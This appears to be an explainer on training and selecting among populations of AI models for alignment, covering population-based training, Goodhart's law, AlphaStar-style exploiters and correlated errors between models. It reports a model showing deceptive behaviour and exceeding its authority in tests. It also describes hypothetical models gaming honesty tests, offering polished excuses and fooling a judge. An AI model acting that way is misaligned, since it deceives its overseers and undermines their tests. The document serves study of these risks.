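# Training populations of AI models for alignment and selecting among them

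## Why train many models and choose among them

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including in situations nobody planned for. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, described it as aligning what a computational agent values with what people value. It is hard because no one can yet write down everything people care about, from moral intuitions to common sense, in a form that a training program can use. Developers of language models rely on written instructions about how the model should behave and on feedback that rewards some responses over others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) distinguishes what training rewards from what a model's later use requires. Much of the difficulty of alignment comes from differences between the two.

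Most attempts to close that gap work on a single model, which developers train, check for faults and train again. Other proposals start from a population, meaning a set of models that developers train or run side by side and compare. Proponents hope that some models will behave better than others and that someone can tell which, but selection may instead favor models that are merely good at the test.

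### How training produces a model

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts from parameters that are random or that come from an earlier stage of training. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by whatever standard the developers chose. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, and it moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

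θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Training on feedback works the same way, except that the program increases a reward instead of reducing a loss.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates two ways training can go wrong. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training will produce a model that pursues it. A developer who got the objective exactly right could still end up with a model that does something else.

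The same training recipe also produces different models when the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, it affects the result mainly through the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025).

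### Produce, score, choose

Population methods share three steps. First, developers produce several models that differ, for instance in their random seed, data or training settings. Next, an evaluator (a person, a program or another model) gives each model a selection score, which evolutionary researchers call fitness. Finally, the developers use the scores to copy strong models, reject weak ones, or combine the outputs of several.

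Developers can select among models repeatedly during training. The best-known method, population-based training (PBT), periodically replaces weak models with copies of strong ones and alters the copied training settings. Because later models descend from earlier winners, an error in the score used for selection carries over from round to round.

They can also choose once, among finished models. *PLLuM* (2025), which developed a family of Polish language models, scored candidates on seven predefined dimensions to decide which ones to align. Testers had already chatted with early candidates to spot looping or incoherent text. Sometimes the candidates are checkpoints, which are snapshots of a single model taken during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) chose checkpoints that showed a strong alignment signal and still gave varied answers. These came earlier in training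 than the checkpoint with the highest reward, which was avoided because a model under this kind of training can collapse into repeating near-identical sentences that earn high reward.

Finally, selection can happen at each output. In best-of-n, a system produces n candidate answers and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. This changes no parameters, but the evaluator has to run every time anyone uses the system, which limits how slow or expensive the evaluator can be.

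A developer can also reject a finished model without having any others to turn to. Hubinger cites the researcher Chris Olah, who likened checking a finished model to a "mulligan", the golfer's term for a free second shot: if you find something wrong, you throw the model away and start over. OpenAI took the first of these steps in September 2026, when it shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it did so because the model had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and a tendency to exceed its authority. With a population, OpenAI would have had other models to test, though they might not have been any better.

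### Why many models might be safer than one

The simplest reason to train many models is that training is partly random, so a developer who trains ten may get one that is better than the rest. Behaviour that matters for safety does vary in this way, at least in small models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless question-and-answer data, using five different seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed, though some of that gap comes from randomness in how the models generate text. A nine-point reduction is worth having, but fine-tuning had made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so even the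 best of the five would have been more harmful than the model was before fine-tuning.

Capabilities also vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran an identical recipe with only the seed changed, and found that training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance that ordinary error bars reflect. This makes recipes harder to compare, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to work out how much extra evidence such comparisons need. People who select among models can use the variance, because it gives them different candidates to choose from.

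The argument from luck assumes that the base rate, the share of aligned models among those a training process produces, is above zero, and that the models do not all succeed or fail together. The second assumption is less certain than it looks. A reader of the Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* objected that alignment may be easy, in which case many training ideas will work, or hard, in which case basically none will. The reply conceded that selection only matters when some ideas work and others don't, but added that even in the easy case it would be surprising if literally everything worked. That seems right, so the value of a population depends on whether some ideas work while others fail, which nobody knows yet.

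Training many models helps only if the evaluator has a test that measures differences the usual score misses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied systems for medical imaging, language processing and health records, all older than today's chatbots. They found that one training pipeline, with only the random seed changed, could produce many models that scored equally well on ordinary test data but behaved very differently under stress tests, which probe particular kinds of behaviour outside the usual data. They called such a pipeline underspecified. If it selects on the ordinary score alone, it returns an arbitrary one of these models, even when another behaves much better. The chosen model also won't be best at everything. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared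 five seeds across a range of language tasks and found none that was better throughout.

A second reason to use many models is that disagreement between them can expose a fault. If five models answer the same question and one answer conflicts with the others, at least one model is wrong, and a person knows to check that question without already knowing the right answer. A system can also abstain (give no output) when the models don't agree enough.

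All this depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.1% of questions. If they always err on the same questions, that figure is 10%, and their agreement adds nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) recounts an explanation by the researchers Allen-Zhu and Li that gives some reason for optimism. They argue that networks that start from different random values come to use different features of the data, and that this is why averaging their predictions works so well. But *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traces cognitive biases in language models chiefly to pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk text. Models that share a pretrained base may well share its faults, even if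 their developers used different random seeds afterwards.

The remaining reason is that comparing behaviour may be easier than specifying it. Lehman uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. If its score counts every mess it cleans up, the robot can do best by making new messes and cleaning those. Someone who watched two such robots at work would have no trouble saying which one they would rather have in the office, even if they could never write the correct formula. Interactive evolutionary computation is built on this idea: people pick which candidates get to breed, in place of a fixed score. (They also get bored and tired, which is a real limit on how far the method scales.)

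Choosing among models assumes that the evaluator can see what matters. Lehman's robot example shows how this assumption can fail. If a person judges each robot by glancing at the room, a robot that hides the mess under the rug wins the comparison. A careful inspection would catch it, but careful inspections take time, and the larger the population, the more tempting a quick check becomes.

### Ten models and an imperfect test

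Suppose a developer has trained ten models and wants an honest one. A model's true value is how good its behaviour really is, here the percentage of situations in actual use in which it is honest. Nobody can measure that before release, so the developer stages 100 situations in which a model could hide a mistake and counts how often each model admits it. This count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true value. The numbers in the table are invented, and the developer cannot see the last column.

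| Model | Test score (proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 71 |
| B | 93 | 90 |
| C | 91 | 84 |
| D | 88 | 86 |
| E | 85 | 69 |
| F | 82 | 80 |
| G | 78 | 74 |
| H | 74 | 77 |
| I | 69 | 62 |
| J | 64 | 57 |

This is a decent test, since the five highest scorers have an average true value of 80 and the five lowest 70. The developer's gain from it depends on selection pressure, which is how strongly a model's chance of survival depends on its score. Under mild pressure, the developer keeps the top five and raises the average true value from 75 to 80. Keeping only the top three raises it to about 82. Under the strongest pressure, the developer keeps only A, whose true value of 71 is worse than the average of 75 from picking at random.

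Suppose A had learned to be careful in the kind of situation used in the test, but not much elsewhere. Its score overstates its honesty by 25 points, compared with 7 for the average member. High scores come from both good conduct and quirks that the test happens to reward, so we should expect to find both at the top of a ranking. Picking the highest scorer is still often sensible, and A would have been a good choice with other invented numbers.

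### Goodhart's law, and choosing versus changing

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Lehman quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of Lehman's examples is a French colonial program in Hanoi that paid people for rat tails to try to exterminate rats. Tails were reasonable evidence of dead rats until they were worth money, and then people began to farm rats.

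How much harm Goodhart's law does depends on how the developer uses the measure. If the developer adds the honesty test to the training objective, gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the direction that raises the score. This might make the model more honest, but it might equally just improve its responses to those 100 situations. If improving those responses takes a smaller change, that is probably what the developer will get. Choosing among finished models doesn't change any of them; Model B, for example, was honest before anyone tested it.

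The post on misalignment detectors illustrates the difference between training on a test and selecting with it. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and both test people by having them translate one sentence. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate it, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster in advance, announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to see it looks up the translation on ChatGPT and collects the money, so Bob is no more likely to find a French speaker than if he had picked a passer-by at random. Gradient descent on a test resembles Bob's method, while rejecting models that fail and drawing fresh ones resembles Alice's. The post concludes that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, but that using one to check finished models is a good idea.

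That contrast holds for pure rejection, where the scores of earlier models don't affect later ones. But in some forms of selection, each generation builds on whatever scored well in the last. Lehman recalls that in Karl Sims's early attempts to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, rewarding forward motion produced tall, rigid bodies that fell or somersaulted forward. Variation and selection found this loophole over many generations, without anyone computing a gradient. A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, also questions the sharp division between training signals and tests, because ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. It argues that some proxies are better held in reserve for testing and others better used in training.

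In practice, developers often work in between. They test a model, find what is wrong, adjust the training and test again, so the test results influence the next model through the developers' decisions. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview that frequent iteration of this kind can overfit an alignment test much as direct training on it would, so the company keeps some of its checks out of the loop. GPT-6.1 Astra may become an example. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* in Digital Trends. If a refined version later passes the same tests, that will be weaker evidence than a first-time pass would have been.

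## How population-based training works

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, but not the settings that govern the training itself. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Yu and Zhu, 2020) defines these settings, called hyperparameters, as the ones that training cannot update. One example is the learning rate, or step size η. If it is too small, the network learns slowly, and if it is too large, the network may never settle on a good solution. A single fixed value is rarely ideal, so many developers start with a high rate and lower it on a schedule, which they have to choose in advance, largely from experience.

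PBT began as a way to find such schedules automatically. Developers could already train many networks in parallel with different hyperparameters and keep the best, but much of the computing went into networks they would discard. They could instead train one network at a time and use each result to choose the next hyperparameters, but every attempt took a full training run. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combined the two approaches by training many networks at once and restarting weak ones, partway through, from a strong one's current weights. This takes no longer than a single training run, though it uses many times the hardware. The paper aimed to improve performance, not alignment, but anyone who wants to breed aligned models this way would use the same basic method.

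### Train, evaluate, exploit, explore

Each member of the population has its own weights θ, hyperparameters h and latest score p, and repeats the following cycle until training ends.

1. **Train.** The member takes a number of gradient steps with its current hyperparameters: θ ← step(θ | h).
2. **Evaluate.** The evaluator scores the member: p ← eval(θ).
3. **Exploit.** Once the member has trained for long enough since its last change, the program compares its score with the others'. If it is doing badly, it throws away its weights and copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better member.
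4. **Explore.** A member that has just copied another alters the copied hyperparameters, so that it doesn't simply repeat the other's training.

Members that are doing well skip the last two steps and continue training. No member has to wait for the others, since each one only needs to read their latest scores and saved weights. At the end, the developer keeps the member with the highest score.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried three rules for deciding which members copy which. In truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a binary tournament, each member picks another at random and copies it if the other has the higher score. The most cautious rule, which they used for some game-playing agents, compares two members on their last ten rewards and copies only if a statistical test suggests the difference isn't luck. To explore new hyperparameter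 values, they usually multiplied each hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random. For image generators they used 2.0 or 0.5, and in some cases they drew a fresh value from the original range.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* compared PBT with equally large groups of networks that never copied each other. For translation, the baseline used settings that people had tuned heavily.

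| Task | Members | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 3D levels (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, four games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, six mini-games (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU, test set) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

PBT's gains range from large to slight and depend on having enough members in the population. With ten members, PBT scored lower than its baseline on two of the four Atari games, although the differences were within the noise. With 80, it scored higher on all four. Jaderberg and colleagues found 20 to 40 members sufficient for consistent improvement.

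Copying weights and changing hyperparameters also seem to work better together than separately. In tests on four DeepMind Lab levels with populations of 20, full PBT beat the baseline on all four. A version that copied only weights beat the baseline on two levels, and a version that copied only hyperparameters beat it on one.

### Two rounds with ten members

Suppose ten members train side by side under truncation selection, and in each round the bottom two copy from the top two. For simplicity, they all stop for evaluation at the same time. The scores are invented.

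| Member | Score, round 1 | Then | Score, round 2 | Then | Whose original weights it now descends from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | trains on | 66 | trains on | 1 |
| 2 | 58 | trains on | 61 | trains on | 2 |
| 3 | 55 | trains on | 63 | trains on | 3 |
| 4 | 54 | trains on | 57 | trains on | 4 |
| 5 | 51 | trains on | 52 | copies 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 49 | trains on | 59 | trains on | 6 |
| 7 | 47 | trains on | 50 | copies 1 | 1 |
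| 8 | 44 | trains on | 56 | trains on | 8 |
| 9 | 38 | copies 1 | 71 | trains on | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | copies 2 | 64 | trains on | 2 |

After the first round, the original weights of members 9 and 10 are gone. Member 9 now has member 1's weights but a higher learning rate, for example 0.012 instead of 0.010. The higher rate works better, and by round two member 9 has overtaken member 1.

The top two members in round two are therefore 9 and 1, which both descend from the original member 1, so members 5 and 7 get weights from that source whichever one they copy. After two rounds the population still has ten members, but four of the original sets of weights are gone, and four members descend from member 1. If this continues long enough, every member may descend from the same ancestor, as happened in the image-generation and Atari runs whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues drew.

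Suppose the score comes from an honesty test, and member 1, like Model A in the earlier example, was ahead partly because of a quirk that the test rewards. After two rounds of PBT, four members probably have that quirk and have been trained further with it. If member 1 was ahead because it really was more honest, copying has spread that honesty just as efficiently.

### Two levels of optimisation

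PBT optimises two quantities at once, and they can differ. Gradient descent adjusts each member's weights to increase its training reward (or reduce its loss), while copying moves the whole population towards a higher selection score. The training objective must be differentiable, or at least allow gradient descent to estimate a gradient, but the selection score can be any number assigned to each member. In principle, that number could come from a panel of people who spent a day with each model.

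Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that is small enough to work through by hand. The developer wants to maximise

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

which reaches its highest value, 1.2, when both parameters are zero. But the developer can only measure Q, and has to train on a substitute with two hyperparameters, h₀ and h₁:

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

Two runs start from θ = (0.9, 0.9). The first uses h = (1, 0), so gradient descent brings θ₀ to zero and leaves θ₁ unchanged. It ends with Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The second uses h = (0, 1) and gets stuck at the same Q, with the parameters swapped. But if the weaker run copies the stronger one's θ every four steps and then slightly changes its own h, the pair reaches the true maximum. Copying accounts for most of the improvement, and changing h adds a little more.

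In this example, the selection score is exactly what the developer wants, but in alignment it is only a proxy. The outer level can correct for a bad training reward only to the extent that the selection score tracks what the developer wants more closely than the training reward does.

Even with ordinary performance measures, selecting models by a score tends to inflate that score. In the translation experiment, PBT selected members by their BLEU score on one set of sentences. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. PBT's advantage was 0.52 points on those sentences and 0.35 on a separate test set. The difference may be partly chance, but one would expect selection to have this effect. For the image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues guarded against the problem by selecting with one version of the quality score and reporting another.

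### Evolving rewards in Capture the Flag

PBT can also change what members are rewarded for during training. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent takes thousands of actions in that time, so the final result gives very little information about which actions were good, and agents trained only on wins and losses learned nothing.

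The game also awards points for events along the way, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The researchers gave each agent an internal reward, a table with its own value for each of 13 such events. Leaving out some detail, the two levels were:

- Inner level: choose the agent's policy π (its way of acting) to maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)], where ρₜ is the game event at time t, w is the agent's table of values, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.
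- Outer level: choose the table w and the hyperparameters to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins, once the agent has trained on them.

Reinforcement learning handled the inner level, and PBT handled the outer level. From time to time the program picked two agents and estimated from past matches how likely a team of copies of the first was to beat a team of copies of the second. A 70% threshold on that estimate determined whether the losing agent copied the other's policy, table and hyperparameters. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

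The reward tables changed over 450,000 games. Early on, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. DeepMind (2019) described the internal rewards as letting agents generate their own goals, but the agents had these goals only because they helped win matches. An agent trained this way would presumably keep tagging opponents in a game where tagging no longer helps, because its internal reward has no term for winning.

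In a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. Jaderberg and colleagues then asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. On randomly generated maps, the testers won only a quarter of their games even after twelve hours of practice. But on a single complex map that stayed the same, they worked out the agents' preferred routes, planned around them and were winning consistently after six hours. None of the agents' training opponents had studied them like that, so selection had never penalised predictable routes.

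### Members that expose weaknesses in the AlphaStar league

One response is to put the testers into the population, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that practises only against the latest version of itself may keep changing strategy without improving. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a good training partner should expose a player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

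In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a league of twelve agents for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat every other player in the league. Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find ways to beat them. The other six, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. All twelve regularly saved frozen copies of themselves, and by the end the main agents and league exploiters had almost 900 of these copies to train against.

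For about half of its games, a main agent met past players in proportion to how much trouble they gave it. Agent A met opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

and the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. Suppose p = 2 and there are three candidates, which A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The values of f are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An average over all opponents would let A ignore a rare strategy that reliably defeats it. This rule makes A play against that strategy until it stops losing.

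The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Once a main exploiter could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, it saved a copy of itself and went back to its starting weights, which came from imitating human games. League exploiters did the same a quarter of the time. The league isn't PBT in the strict sense, because exploiters restarted from a common origin instead of copying a better member. Restarting also kept the exploiters from all turning into versions of the current champion.

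The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. In a smaller version of the experiment, main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating (the system that chess uses) of 1540, compared with 1824 for those that trained with both kinds of exploiter, a gap that corresponds to winning about 84% of games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters that train towards specific goals are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

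Alignment training might use the same arrangement, with some models searching for situations in which the main model lies or oversteps its instructions. The main obstacle is determining whether an exploiter has succeeded. StarCraft's rules determine who won, but someone has to judge whether a model's answer was a lie. An exploiter might then learn to find cases that fool the judge instead of cases where the main model misbehaves.

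### Why copying on current scores is greedy

PBT copies the networks that currently perform best, even if others would end up better. The learning rate is the clearest example. Lowering it usually gives an immediate jump in performance, but a network whose rate drops too early ends up worse than one that keeps a high rate for longer. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) showed this happening on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Members that happened to lower their rate early scored higher, the others copied them, and soon the whole population was training at a low rate. Networks trained on the schedules PBT found classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

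FIRE PBT, a remedy for PBT's greediness, splits the population into groups, two in the simplest version. The child group runs ordinary PBT on current scores and so becomes greedy. The parent group supplies it with promising weights, and its members are compared by how fast they would improve. To measure this, an extra run called an evaluator copies a parent member's weights, takes the hyperparameters of the best child member, and trains for a while. If the evaluator does clearly better than that child member, the child member copies the evaluator's weights. A parent member can keep a high learning rate and a mediocre score for a long time, as long as its weights improve quickly once the learning rate is lowered.

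Rates of improvement can only be compared between networks at a similar level, since it is easier to gain five points from 40% than from 75%. The program therefore looks for a range of scores that both training curves cover. Suppose one evaluator starts at 60% and reaches 66% after a thousand steps, while another starts at 50%, later passes 60%, and reaches 70% a thousand steps after that. The second wins because it improved faster from 60%. This assumes, as Dalibard and Jaderberg state, that when two networks perform similarly and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will finish higher.

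On ImageNet the assumption seems to have held well enough. The schedules from FIRE PBT reached 76.5% accuracy with 50 runs and 76.0% with 22, both well above ordinary PBT's result with 50. But 76.5% only matches the hand-tuned schedule. Each training run used about 4 TPU-core-days (one core of Google's AI chip running for a day), so a 50-run experiment used about 200. A developer who already had a good schedule would have gained nothing from that computation. The case for the method is stronger on new problems where nobody knows a good schedule yet.

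Greedy copying could do similar damage when the score measures behaviour. Suppose one member quickly learns to give polished excuses for its mistakes, which the evaluator half believes, while another is slowly learning to admit them. If copying happens early, the second member disappears before its honesty improves its score. FIRE PBT might save it, but only if admitting mistakes eventually scores better than making excuses, because the method looks further ahead without correcting a bad measure.

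### Language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) have since applied PBT to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They use it in the stage after pretraining where a model practises tasks that a program can check, such as puzzles with a known answer. Normally researchers choose the hyperparameters, train one model, look at the result and adjust the settings for the next run. Xu and colleagues instead train several models in parallel and periodically score them on a validation set, which contains tasks kept out of the training data. The training program then stops the low scorers, duplicates the high scorers and alters their hyperparameters.

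The resulting models did better on reasoning benchmarks and tool-use tasks than groups of models that used the same total compute but trained independently. This is a fair test of whether the copying and retuning help, because both groups get more attempts than a single run. It doesn't show that a population beats one model trained with the entire budget. The population could also start from poor hyperparameters and find better ones during training, which may be the more practical benefit, because a failed run of a large model is expensive.

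All of these tests measure capability, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues give good reason to think that the PBT procedure works on language models. Whether it would spread honesty as well as it spreads problem-solving depends on having a score for honesty that is nearly as reliable as these checks.

### What a record of a run should contain

Someone who sees only the winner of a PBT run can't tell how far to trust its score. A score of 95 on an honesty test is stronger evidence of honesty if the developer trained one model and tested it once than if 40 members took the same test every few hours and the program kept copying whichever did best. An outsider therefore needs every score, along with the time of the test and the number of test cases, and at least one score from a test that wasn't used for selection.

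The record should also list every copying event: which member copied which, when, under what rule, and how the hyperparameters changed. These entries show where the selection pressure came from and make it possible to test whether the hyperparameter schedule produced a good score. Dalibard and Jaderberg traced back the sequence of hyperparameters behind each best score and trained a new network from scratch on the same sequence. If the new network does as well, the schedule explains the score. If it does much worse, the original score probably came from lucky weights or from the selection itself.

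Anyone can work out the members' ancestry from the copying events. This matters most when a developer cites agreement within the population as evidence. In the worked example, a developer could report after two rounds that ten models had all passed some further test. Those models descend from only six starting points, and four of the ten come from the same one, so their passes are far from ten independent pieces of evidence.

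Discarded members are the easiest thing to leave out of the record, because a member that copies another overwrites its own weights by default. Without them, nobody can estimate the base rate of aligned models or check whether selection was discarding good ones. Most of the record takes little extra work to keep, since PBT already needs a shared store for members' scores and saved weights, and the developer mainly has to stop deleting things from it. The saved weights of large language models take up a lot of space, so a developer might reasonably keep only the last version of each member before it was overwritten. Someone with a better honesty test could still use those versions to find out what members 9 and 10 were like.

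## Making the members of a population differ

A developer who wants the members of a population to make different mistakes has five obvious things to vary, at very different prices.

| What varies | What it costs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | One more fine-tuning run | The order of training batches and the starting values of any new parameters |
| Training data | A second dataset, plus the run | The examples and instructions the model learns from |
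| Objective | A second reward or set of rules to write and check, plus the run | The behaviour that training reinforces |
| Base model | A download for an open model, or a full pretraining run for a new one | Knowledge and habits from pretraining |
| Developer | Fees, and loss of control over training | The whole pipeline, though rival developers use much of the same public text |

Researchers often measure how much variety a method adds by calculating the error correlation between two models, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for language models acting as judges, which read two responses and pick the better one. Two versions of the open model Qwen whose training differed only in the seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged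 0.24. Changing the seed therefore made errors partly independent, but less so than using a different model. Further training with reinforcement learning lowered the average correlation across three open models only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Varying the developer or the architecture reduces shared errors only modestly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models from a public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8, so most of the overlap remains when models share neither.

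### How copying removes variety

PBT steadily makes the members of a population more alike, however varied they are at the start. In the earlier example with ten members, the copying rule would leave all ten descended from a single original after roughly 30 rounds on average, even if the scores were pure noise. With real scores this would probably happen sooner, because they partly carry over from one round to the next.

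Suppose that three of the ten original members have a fault that doesn't affect their scores, and that further training neither adds nor removes it. Once all the members share one ancestor, there is a 30% chance that all of them have the fault and a 70% chance that none do. Before the copying, the members would have disagreed on cases where the fault mattered, and someone might have noticed, but afterwards they would agree on those cases whether or not they were right.

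A developer could run several separate populations that never copy from each other. But Jaderberg and colleagues needed 20 to 40 members for consistent gains, so each population has to be fairly large, and running several multiplies the compute required.

When two closely related released models both get a question wrong, they can give the same wrong answer almost every time. Kim and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and the related Llama 3.1 70B did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Such similarity can't always be predicted from the models' names. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

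### When five models all fail

Suppose each of five models fails on 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all five fail together on 0.1⁵ of cases, or 0.001%. Now suppose that 2% of cases defeat every model, perhaps because they all learned the same false claim. The rate at which all n models fail is then

s + (1 − s)aⁿ

where s is the share of cases that defeat everyone and a is each model's failure rate on the remaining cases. To keep each model's total at 10%, a has to be about 8.2%. With five models the formula gives 2.0004%, about 2,000 times the independent figure. A thousand models would still all fail together on 2% of cases.

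The error correlation between any two of these models is low, at 0.18. However, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which uses the same formula, shows that with three or more models, no measurement of pairs can determine how often they all fail. In a four-question example, model A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, and model B gets 1 and 3 wrong. If model C gets 2 and 3 wrong, the three never all fail on the same question. If C gets 1 and 4 wrong instead, all three fail on question 1. In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one error, and every pairwise correlation is zero.

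Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while an estimate from the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A few of the 17 might be mistakes in the answer key. Shared failures also depend on the question format. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right on every question, as usually happens when enough models guess among four options. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same ten.

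### Independently written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. By the 1980s, engineers had put pairs of programs into the Airbus A310's flap controls and Swedish railway signalling. The reliability calculations assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

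Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

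Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and on two cases eight failed together. Programs from different universities had the same faults. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also indicates a straight line.

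About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, rejecting models that fail a test might leave a population whose remaining faults are mostly shared. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program, and that it showed voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that voting is useless.

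*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in every language and in most of the agent systems.

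Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Most of that gain came from outvoting the worst programs, since 27 of the 48 had no failures. A developer with a good enough test could have picked one of those 27 instead of using a vote.

### Shared errors in language models

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they had different developers and architectures.

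Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure, CAPA, asks how much they agree beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their answers are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so we expect them to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that κ between models of similar ability from different developers rose with accuracy.

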